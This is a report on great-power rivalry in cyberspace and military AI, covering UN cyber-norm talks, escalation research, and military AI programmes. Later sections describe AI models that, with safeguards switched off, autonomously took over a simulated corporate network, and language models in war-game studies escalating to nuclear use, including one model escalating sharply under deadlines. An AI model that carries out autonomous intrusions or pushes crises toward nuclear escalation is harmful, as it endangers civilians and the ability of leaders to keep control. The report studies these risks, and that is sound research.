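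On 11 July 2025 the group adopted its final report and agreed to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes how the text changed in its last drafts. The table shows some of the proposals that were changed or dropped.

| Proposal | Some of the states against it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Say when a cyberattack counts as a use of force | Russia, Cuba, Iran | Removed |
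| Say that the law of armed conflict applies | Russia, China, Iran, North Korea | Left out |
| Promote "exclusively" peaceful uses of the technology | United States, Italy, Brazil | "Exclusively" removed |
| Recommend work on new norms | United States, Canada, the Netherlands | Reduced to a remark that new norms could emerge |
| Adopt a checklist for carrying out existing norms | Russia, Iran | Postponed |
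| Set up a standing group on international law | United States, EU members, China | Dropped |

China, Iran and Cuba wanted to keep the word "exclusively" because they feared that weaker language would legitimise force in cyberspace. The United States and others replied that armies were already using cyber operations in wars, so the report should concentrate on the law that limits them. Both arguments are reasonable. But under the consensus rule, each side could remove the other's wording, so the report contained neither a firm commitment to peaceful use nor a statement that the laws of war protect civilians from cyberattacks. Bean's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* calls the agreement a breakthrough given how deeply states disagreed, but finds that they weakened important language.

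### The permanent body and its first year

The Global Mechanism holds one week of plenary meetings and one week of thematic meetings a year, as Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) explains. A review conference every fifth year can change how the body works but does not decide whether it continues. Only the plenary can take decisions, and each one needs consensus. The two thematic groups are less formal, and both can draft recommendations and hear from outside experts. One deals with threats to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, and the other with training and equipping states that have few cyber specialists.

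With a permanent body, diplomats no longer have to argue every few years about what should replace the current one, but they also lose their deadline. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* attributes the earlier agreements largely to the pressure of an expiring mandate, and leaves open whether a review conference four years away can create the same pressure.

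The first meeting, on 30 and 31 March 2026, was mostly about procedure. States elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, to chair the first two years. Russia did not oppose her, but it complained that UN officials had circulated her name in advance and treated silence as consent, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). It then insisted that member states, not the chair, must choose the diplomats who would lead the thematic groups. Iran, China and Belarus agreed with Russia, while the EU, the United States and Australia wanted to let López proceed. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* records that the session ended with no agreement on who would choose these diplomats or on an agenda. Mexico's delegate argued that consensus should not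 give states a veto over discussion, but no rule prevents a state from using it that way.

López spent the next months in private consultations. When the first full session opened on 20 July, states adopted an agenda for both 2026 and 2027 without objection. She confirmed that Australia and Egypt would lead the thematic group on threats, and that Malaysia and the Netherlands would lead the one on training. Some states, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, still thought that states should have elected the leaders, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

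López had less success with outside organisations. Of the 92 that applied to attend, 50 were shut out, because a single state can object without giving a reason. She spoke to the eight states that had objected, but none changed its mind, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The forum is open to every government, but many of the organisations it excluded operate networks or study attacks on them, so the states lost some of the people best able to tell them what was happening.

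The main substantive disagreement has changed little since 1998. Russia wants a treaty, and with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria it has circulated a concept for a UN convention on information security. NAIIS, a Russian association that works on the subject, reports that in July Russia's delegation again stressed binding agreements. Western governments want states to carry out the existing norms before writing new ones. In EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union gave priority to the eight confidence-building measures already agreed.

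Neither position addresses the problem of verification. A treaty would make the legal consequences of an attack more serious, but it would not help anyone find hidden code in a rival's computers. The UN Charter is already binding, and it did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The Western position, which is to carry out the existing norms more faithfully, does nothing about conduct that the norms allow, including some of the most dangerous conduct.

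Since July, López has circulated proposed topics, begun assembling a pool of experts and sent out discussion questions. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first thematic meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

### Power grids and telephone networks

Russia used cyberattacks in its war while its diplomats took part in the talks. About an hour before the invasion on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by Viasat and used by the Ukrainian military. The attack also cut remote access to some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. According to the American security company Mandiant, Russian military hackers caused a power cut in Ukraine in October 2022 while Russian missiles were hitting the country's grid. In December 2023 an attack shut down Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator with about 24 million customers, for days. Ukraine and its volunteers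 have attacked Russian networks too.

These operations show little sign that the norms restrained Russia. The missile strikes on the same power grid make it hard to believe that Russia would have done more without the norms, though it is possible.

The Chinese campaign that Western governments call Volt Typhoon is more relevant to a spiral between blocs. In February 2024, American agencies and their partners reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside American energy, water, transport and communications networks, in some cases for at least five years. Many of these systems held little worth spying on, and the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. China denies this.

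The 2015 norms do not forbid a state from breaking into another state's networks and waiting there. The United States tried to have the final report of July 2025 mention malicious code planted in infrastructure for later use, but Digital Watch reports that the issue was left out for lack of consensus. The United States may have planted such code itself. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that it had put potentially crippling code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning after Russian hackers had probed American utilities. President Trump called the story untrue.

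If the reports are accurate, this is close to the worst of Jervis's four worlds. Planted access is hard to tell apart from spying, and each government has a reason to use its access early in a crisis, before the other side finds and removes it. A ban on planting code in civilian power and water systems would bind both blocs equally, but it would be extremely hard to verify, and no such limit has come close to adoption.

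Salt Typhoon, another campaign that Western governments attribute to China, broke into telephone companies, including at least nine in the United States. It collected call records and in some cases the communications of senior politicians. The campaign alarmed American officials, but it is hardly evidence that a UN promise failed, because it was spying, which the norms do not forbid and most large states do to each other.

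Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, concludes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the work on norms. The incidents support this, though they involve two separate failures. Russia ignored a norm it had accepted, while the reported Chinese and American intrusions exploited a gap in the norms that remains open because the forum decides by consensus.

### Has anyone used the contact points or the norms?

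The directory of contact points has grown quickly. When it opened on 9 May 2024, 92 states had named officials, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* later put the number above 120. In March 2025 the working group ran exercises over four days for officials to practise using it. Zimbabwe's delegate called the directory one of the group's most practical achievements. It may well be valuable to a small state with no embassy in Moscow or Beijing.

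There seems to be no published case of the directory calming a dangerous incident. A standard form for messages did not make it into the 2025 report. EU Cyber Direct lists making the directory a working crisis tool as a task for the coming years. The EU regards the directory as a supplement for states that lack other contacts, but the main rivals generally have them. In a United Nations transcript from July, Vanuatu's delegate pointed out that a handful of officials in Vanuatu must run all such channels at once. The delegate added that confidence depends on "the certainty of what happens when one is used".

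The evidence for bilateral channels is better. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended their nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange messages around the clock, to cover cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016, after Russian hackers had interfered in the American election campaign, the Obama administration used this link to warn Moscow. According to NBC News, it wrote that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied to actions in cyberspace, and that the United States would hold Russia to it. The wording closely follows what the UN experts had agreed in 2013. American officials saw no attack on the voting systems on election day, but nobody can show that the warning was the reason.

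This is probably the best evidence for the UN talks, although the rule came from a group of 15 states and the channel from two states.

Private talks also had some effect later. At a summit in Geneva in June 2021, President Biden gave Putin a list of 16 types of infrastructure that he wanted off limits to cyberattacks, and their officials began meeting about criminal hackers in Russia. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a gang that had extorted money from American companies. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended this cooperation within weeks. In December 2024 Chinese and American officials met in Geneva. According to the Wall Street Journal, the Americans took an ambiguous Chinese remark to mean that the Volt Typhoon intrusions were a warning about US support for Taiwan. If they were right, they learned more about China's intentions from one closed meeting than from years of open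 sessions. The meeting may also have made them more afraid, which is a risk in any honest exchange between rivals.

Governments use the norms when they accuse each other of cyberattacks. In July 2022 an attack that Albania blamed on Iran disabled many Albanian government services. The White House condemned it as a breach of the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public. When the EU attributed the Viasat attack to Russia in May 2022, it likewise accused Moscow of acting against expectations that all UN members had set. Such statements make it easier for many states to condemn an attack together, which may make such attacks slightly less attractive.

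Albania also showed restraint. Its prime minister considered asking its NATO allies to treat the attack as an attack on all of them, but decided against it, and Albania expelled Iran's diplomats instead. There is no sign that the UN norms influenced his decision. Researchers have found similar restraint in many other cases, and this pattern may explain the lack of wars over cyberattacks better than diplomacy does.

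### Do cyberattacks lead to armed conflict?

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness built one of the main datasets on whether cyberattacks escalate. Their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018) covers 192 publicly reported cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. They recorded who attacked whom, whether the aim was to disrupt, spy or do damage, and how severe the effects were. Most of the operations were mild, and rivals rarely replied with something much worse. In an earlier study of 126 pairs of rivals, Valeriano and Maness found that only 20 pairs had used cyber operations against each other between 2001 and 2011.

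Even in a war, cyberattacks may do little to drive the fighting. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared 1,841 cyberattacks in the Ukraine conflict with more than 26,000 military operations between 2014 and 2016. Bursts of cyberattacks did not help predict the fighting that followed, though they should have if hackers were helping troops or provoking the other side.

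These counts include only disclosed operations, and the most alarming ones may stay secret. States may also avoid any cyberattack that they expect a rival to answer with bombs. In that case, the record would contain mostly mild attacks because severe ones are dangerous, and it would not show that cyberattacks carry little risk of escalation.

The sample is also small for estimating the risk of a rare disaster. Even if none of the 192 operations had caused a war, that record would be consistent, by the usual statistical standard, with a risk as high as 1.5 percent per operation, which few governments would knowingly accept.

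Experiments can test whether people respond differently to cyberattacks than to other attacks that do the same damage. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) described attacks on the United States to members of the American public and asked how the country should respond. The attacks were cyber, conventional or nuclear, but their effects were the same. Respondents were considerably less willing to escalate after a cyberattack, so their answers did not depend only on the damage.

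The public does not decide how to retaliate, though leaders may worry about its anger. The gap may also close when people die. Ryan Shandler and colleagues (2022) showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television reports of invented attacks on infrastructure. Among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for military retaliation. Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, found that the covertness of an attack mattered most, including how certain people were about who had done it. If so, part of the restraint comes from doubt about the attacker, and better evidence could weaken that restraint.

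Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain why cyberattacks rarely escalate in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). Cyber operations depend on secrecy, which lets both sides pretend that nothing happened. They usually take a long time to prepare, so a government that wants to retaliate quickly may have nothing ready. Their effects tend to be limited and temporary, and they are hard to distinguish from spying, which states have learned to tolerate. A government can therefore use a cyberattack to respond without doing much damage. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off air strikes, and the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iranian systems instead.

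The strongest reason to doubt that this record will hold is that cyber operations can relieve pressure in fairly calm times but add to it in an acute crisis, as Jason Healey and Jervis argued in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). A government that believes war is close has more reason to disable its rival's networks first, and the rival may take any intrusion it finds as the start of the attack. Most of the recorded incidents happened when neither side expected a major war, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if China and the United States were close to fighting over Taiwan and one of them found the other's code in its power grid.

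States do sometimes respond to hacking with armed force. In May 2019, after stopping an attempted cyberattack, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit. But the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the hacking did not start the fighting.

The evidence on link three of the argument suggests that an ordinary cyberattack is unlikely to cause a war between blocs. This limits how much credit any forum deserves for preventing one. It also suggests that talks should focus on the exceptions, such as lethal attacks and intrusions into systems that a rival needs for its defence.

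### What AI changes

AI most clearly weakens the Lonergans' point about preparation. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The typical cost for the newer model was $168. In April, a model had only just beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time.

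The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Taking over a company's computers is also different from keeping a city's electricity off for a month. Still, if breaking in takes days and costs little, a government is more likely to have an attack ready in a crisis.

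AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory have become more frequent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

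More frequent serious attacks would raise the risk of armed conflict even if each attack were no more dangerous than before. *Cyber Strategy* records about 13 operations a year. If each had a one in a thousand chance of starting an armed conflict, the yearly risk would be 1.3 percent. Ten times as many operations would raise it to about 12 percent. The real numbers are unknown, and more petty crime would not raise the risk in this way, but a low risk per attack keeps the total risk low only while serious attacks stay fairly rare.

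More groups can also now carry out cyberattacks that once required a state. If criminals with a cheap AI model shut down a port during a crisis, the victim may blame its rival, and the rival may be unable to prove it was not involved. At the July session, several delegations described AI as a tool that speeds up attacks and lets less capable groups carry them out.

AI could reduce some of these dangers. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and a country with secure networks has less reason to fear a surprise attack. But defenders have to install the repairs, and many water companies and hospitals are slow to do so. Nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

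*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a war game by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, put 580 players in charge of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. It varied whether they had a way into the enemy's nuclear command system and whether their own was vulnerable. Players who had a way in and trusted it too much became more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. This was a greater danger than fear of being hacked, which did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. Vulnerable players did sometimes give subordinates the authority to launch, or automate the decision. The players were not real leaders and the game did not test AI, but AI models that find many more ways into rival networks could make governments overconfident in the same way.

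A contact directory cannot correct overconfidence, but it would be more useful after the attack on the port, when a government needs to say quickly that it was not responsible and offer to help find out who was. The 2015 norm on answering requests for help already calls for much of this. Whether the accused government is believed will depend on what evidence it can show and whether the few officials who answer its messages are available when the attack begins.

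## Military AI programmes, 2014 to 2026: who reacted to whom

The best test of link two, the matching response, is what officials wrote and said when they launched each programme. There is a fair amount of this evidence on AI, but officials seeking funding have good reason to mention a rival whatever their real motive.

| Date | Programme | Reason its sponsors gave |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | US Third Offset | New Russian and Chinese weapons |
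| April 2017 | US Project Maven | Unnamed "adversaries and competitors" |
| July 2017 | China's national AI plan | Growth, and competition with developed countries |
| October 2019 | Russia's national AI strategy | Mainly the civilian economy |
| August 2023 | US Replicator | The size of China's forces |
| January 2026 | US "AI-first" strategy | Unnamed adversaries and the pace of commercial AI |

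### From the Third Offset to China's plan

The United States began its military AI programme in response to its rivals' advances in other weapons, not their AI. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for new military technology that became known as the Third Offset. The United States had twice before offset larger Soviet forces with better weapons, first nuclear bombs and later stealth aircraft and guided weapons. Hagel said that new Russian and Chinese anti-ship, anti-aircraft and cyber weapons seemed designed to counter American strengths. His deputy, Robert Work, then put AI at the centre of the plan.

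Chinese officers closely studied the US Third Offset strategy. Elsa Kania, an American analyst who read their journals, reported in 2017 that it had influenced their early thinking about AI. They were coming to expect "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI takes part in everything from sensors to command, as the next stage after warfare built on computer networks. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players. Two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI told the New York Times that the defeat had a profound effect on Chinese politicians.

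In July 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. By early 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced AI initiatives of their own, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. China's plan is mostly about industry and public services, but it includes a passage on moving AI quickly into defence. In a 2019 defence paper, the government accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority through innovation and admitted that China's own forces lagged far behind the leading militaries.

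Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI project, started three months before China published its plan. Work's founding memo mentioned increasingly capable adversaries. But analysts had far more drone video than they could watch, so the project's first task was to search footage from the campaign against Islamic State, which had no AI programme for the Pentagon to match. In its first AI strategy, completed in 2018, the Pentagon did name Chinese and Russian spending on military AI as a threat to American advantages.

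There is therefore some evidence that by 2019 each government was reacting to the other in its strategies and general priorities. Nothing in these documents shows either government choosing a particular AI weapon because the other had one.

Russia fits the pattern less well. It set up a fund for advanced military research in 2012, two years before the Third Offset. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world", and American officials have quoted him ever since, but Russia's national AI strategy of 2019 hardly mentions the armed forces. When Russia tested an armed ground robot in Syria in 2018, the operators kept losing contact with it. The invasion of Ukraine seems to have since changed Russian programmes much more than any American document has.

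### Replicator and the "AI-first" force

The clearest statement that one side was reacting to the other came in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The programme, Replicator, was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Hicks was responding to the size of China's forces rather than to its military AI, and she chose autonomous systems because the United States could not build ships as fast as China.

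China's interest in such weapons predates Replicator. Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces in October 2022, ten months before Hicks spoke. At an exercise in 2025, the Chinese army displayed four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, as Peter Quaranto notes in a 2026 essay for the Kroc Institute, a centre for peace studies. American plans may have influenced the robots, but there is no published record of this.

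According to the trade publication DroneXL (2026), Replicator had difficulty meeting its targets, and the Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command in late 2025. Its successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, took over a programme that Breaking Defense (2026) describes as intended particularly for the Pacific. If Chinese planners matched Replicator, they were responding more to its announcement than to an actual force.

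On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, signed a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He ordered seven projects, including one to build AI agents that would help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The public text refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" but names no country, though a classified annex may. Hegseth describes military AI as a race driven by the accelerating pace of commercial AI in America. No Chinese or Russian programme is known to have started in response, but that means little after less than a year, because weapons take longer to plan and build.

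### Rivalry, commerce or the battlefield

These programmes have three plausible explanations. Militaries may be matching their rivals, modernising in parallel because companies have made AI much better and cheaper, or copying what works in current wars.

Commercial motives explain the timing well. Hegseth told his department to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, so the military's pace now depends partly on when AI companies release them. He also wanted to draw on hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment. Even a country with no serious rival would have some reason to adopt technology this useful, as armies did with computers.

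Cheap technology can also make rivalry worse. In Richardson's equations, two blocs that each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a fatigue of 1 eventually stop arming. If cheaper AI cuts fatigue to 0.7, the race grows without limit even if neither bloc becomes more afraid of the other, because the product of the fatigue coefficients (0.49) is then smaller than the product of the sensitivities (0.64).

The war in Ukraine is the main source of battlefield lessons. When jamming cuts a drone's radio link, software that recognises the target can steer the drone over the last stretch. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the team behind its first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Ukraine sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with explosive boats that cost a few tens of millions in all. In 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its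 armed forces for drones, and within months Russia moved to match it by announcing one of its own.

Other governments are watching the war in Ukraine. In April 2026 the Pentagon presented its largest-ever request for drones, and Lieutenant General Steven Whitney justified it by pointing to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with other drones. He said such weapons were changing in weeks instead of years (DefenseScoop, *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, 2026). Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge from current conflicts.

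*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the 2017 Project Maven, to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli air strikes of February to April 2026. A tool first built to sort video of insurgents was now being used in a war against a state. Other governments could see this as a reason to buy similar systems, even if they have no quarrel with Washington, and those that do could see it as a threat.

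The explanations overlap, sometimes in one document. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says the budget reflects the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and on the same page complains that American forces are slow to apply lessons from modern battlefields. Rivalry probably best explains where the Pentagon expects to fight and how it argues for money. Commercial progress and the war in Ukraine better explain why spending jumped when it did. If so, talks that made Washington and Beijing less afraid of each other would slow these programmes somewhat, but both armies would still buy better models and copy successful drones.

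### Does military AI count as an arms race?

Scharre has argued for years that military competition in AI is not an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies a test Wallace used in 1979, under which two rivals are racing only if their military spending grows abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth is about 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in a race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. Private companies spent far more, but mostly on products unrelated to weapons.

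He repeated the point to 80,000 Hours in October 2025, putting AI at about 1 percent of the defence budget. "That's not an arms race," he said. "That's not even a priority." He thought the real contest was over adoption. The American laboratories' lead hardly matters on the battlefield if the best Chinese laboratories trail them by a year at most and the US military is five years or more behind both.

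The Pentagon has since asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the supply of forces under attack in the 2027 financial year, four times the $13.4 billion it sought for autonomous systems a year earlier. The share of the defence budget rose from a little over 1 percent to about 3.6 percent of the new request. The total request of $1.5 trillion is 42 percent larger than the current budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That increase is well past Wallace's threshold.

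The proposed increase in funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, is misleading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all the department's unmanned programmes, including training and maintenance. Much of the money would also pay for drones that people steer by remote control.

Congress has not approved all of this. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October to run such forces, and that the money to start it depends on a separate spending bill that may not pass. The Pentagon is pressing ahead anyway. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes new instructions from the officials in charge of setting up the command.

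An arms race also requires a second participant. China's published defence budget rose 7.2 percent in 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold, and the budget has no separate line for AI. Outside estimates of Chinese spending are considerably higher than the official figure. On the published numbers, only the United States would pass the spending test, and only if Congress approves the money. Scharre's conclusion may still hold, but his argument that the sums are too small to matter looks out of date.

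Scharre's critics could also say that spending is the wrong measure, because software that doubles the speed of an attack may cost less than a single warship. He partly concedes this, accepting that militaries may be in an "arms race in speed", in the sense biologists use for predators and prey that keep evolving to outrun each other. Quaranto says flatly that the United States and China are racing to build AI weapons and that this contributes to record military spending. His examples show that both are building such weapons, but not that each is reacting to the other.

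Some writers object to the label "arms race" because of its effect on policy. An essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that AI "is not an arm" and that people usually declare an arms race to win more money or to attack those in office. Another in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argues that talk of a race implies a finish line and makes modest advantages seem like necessities, which nobody then weighs against their drawbacks. Hegseth's strategy partly supports their objection. He refers to "the AI arms race" as a fact and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system does what its users intend). A government that believes it is in a race may act accordingly, whatever its rival is doing.

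### How the competition could end in war

Robert Work asked what the United States would do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people but made worse decisions. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to automate even if both would prefer not to. Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. Leaders would then struggle to limit or end a war, and a hotline would do little good if the exchange of fire ended before anyone could use it.

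**Under-tested systems.** Fear of falling behind can also lead militaries to rush weapons into service. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. AI makes testing harder because a system that works in trials may fail in conditions missing from its training data. Hegseth's strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. If an untested drone struck the wrong ship, the other side could mistake it for a deliberate attack.

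Two automated systems that each work as designed can still cause a disaster by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to one another, and then largely recovered. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too fast. Nobody can impose such a halt on two armies, so the blocs would have to agree on one beforehand. Automated air defences already have a milder form of this problem. In 2003 American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen.

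Uncertainty about the balance of power can make war more likely. Suppose two blocs dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cause each of them losses of 10, whoever wins. If both think the chances of winning are even, each expects 40 from fighting, so any division that gives each more than 40 is better for both than war. But if each believes its AI gives it a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 60, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Scharre points out that nobody can tell whose drone-swarm software is better without a fight. People also tend to overrate what AI can do.

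**Threats to nuclear forces.** A state that fears for its missile launchers may hurry its commanders and rely on AI to warn it of an attack, even though there is almost no real data on such attacks for the AI to learn from. In the 1980s, a Soviet system called VRYAN collected signs of a coming American strike, such as the stocks in blood banks. KGB officers had to keep producing reports, so they filled it with worthless ones. Even a good system would mostly raise false alarms. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and the system raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

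Scharre does not think these dangers make war inevitable. An autonomous boat might ram another vessel in the South China Sea, but he doubts this would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse. AI might even make surprise attacks harder. American intelligence saw Russia preparing to invade Ukraine, although this did not stop the invasion, and drones now make it difficult for either army there to gather troops for an attack unnoticed. Losing the element of surprise hurts the attacker, and this is the best reason to doubt that military AI has to push the blocs towards Jervis's worst case.

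### Language models in simulated crises

No two AI-equipped great powers have fought a war, so some researchers have used AI models to simulate one. In the best-known early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of eight invented nations. Each leader could negotiate, arm, attack or use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz recount that all five models tended to escalate, some of them suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Violent and nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models took at least some. The models tested are now several generations old.

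In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other and against copies of themselves in 21 simulated nuclear crises based loosely on the early Cold War. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

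In 95 percent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and in 76 percent the models threatened strategic nuclear attack. After a nuclear-level move, which could be a threat or signal as well as actual use, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time, and no model ever conceded or withdrew.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every time to the other two models. When there was a deadline, it escalated sharply if defeat looked certain, and it won 75 percent of its games.

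Payne also built in accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of coming out more extreme than the model intended, and only the side that had made the move knew it was a mistake. At 10 percent per action, a dozen actions carry a 72 percent chance of at least one accident. Accidents of some kind occurred in 86 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. GPT-5.2 caused two of those wars, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme action it had chosen.

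The game's rules explain part of the violence. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne also gave one leader a dangerously high tolerance for risk and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. A real president who uses a nuclear weapon faces allies, voters, generals and the prospect of dying, all of which matter more than a few points of territory.

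*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removed the opponent and the scoring. It gave eight American and Chinese models 151 situations, varying the country and the wording, and asked them to choose from a fixed list of options. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, including GPT-5.2, which had used them so readily under Payne's deadlines. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

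The gap between the two studies suggests that test design matters at least as much as the model. Chance matters too, since all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent).

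Neither study compared its models with people, so neither can show that AI is more aggressive than human leaders. An earlier war game between the United States and China, which Jensen and colleagues cite, did make that comparison and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more likely danger is that a model shapes the options and assessments that reach a leader. A staff officer who asks a model once may get a recommendation that it would have reversed if asked again. A gap of 30 days between a model's release and its use by American forces leaves little time to test how it behaves under a deadline.

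Jensen and colleagues also asked the models whether to join agreements that limit nuclear weapons. Two of them, GLM and Gemini, refused about 70 percent of the time when they could only accept or decline. When the researchers repeated a few of these questions and allowed other answers, the models chose neither option in 14 of 24 replies and instead proposed to cooperate under certain conditions.

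## Open talks on autonomous weapons and military AI, 2013 to 2026

Governments have tried to restrain military AI through three sets of talks, each with different rules for making decisions. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits weapons such as incendiary bombs, meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. At the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, each government chooses whether to endorse the final text. The UN General Assembly votes, so a majority can pass a resolution that the strongest military powers oppose. Many of the same governments have taken part in all three, which makes it easier to see how much a forum's rules matter.

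### Thirteen years in Geneva

The weapons convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. About a third of the UN's members, including Iran and North Korea, are not parties.

The convention has sometimes acted despite its consensus rule. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, while a Chinese company was offering one for sale and the United States was developing laser weapons. All five permanent members of the Security Council have since joined the ban. They gave up little, because nobody's war plans depended on blinding soldiers, and lasers that measure distances or guide bombs stayed legal. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because armies expect to win battles with them.

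The members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met informally from 2014 and in a formal group from 2017. In 2019 the members agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

Most proposals since then have combined a ban with regulation. The ban would cover weapons that no commander could use lawfully, such as a drone that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Regulation would cover the rest, and might limit a weapon's targets, search area and operating time, and require that a person be able to switch it off. A gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a warship would stay legal. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, would also ban autonomous weapons that target people.

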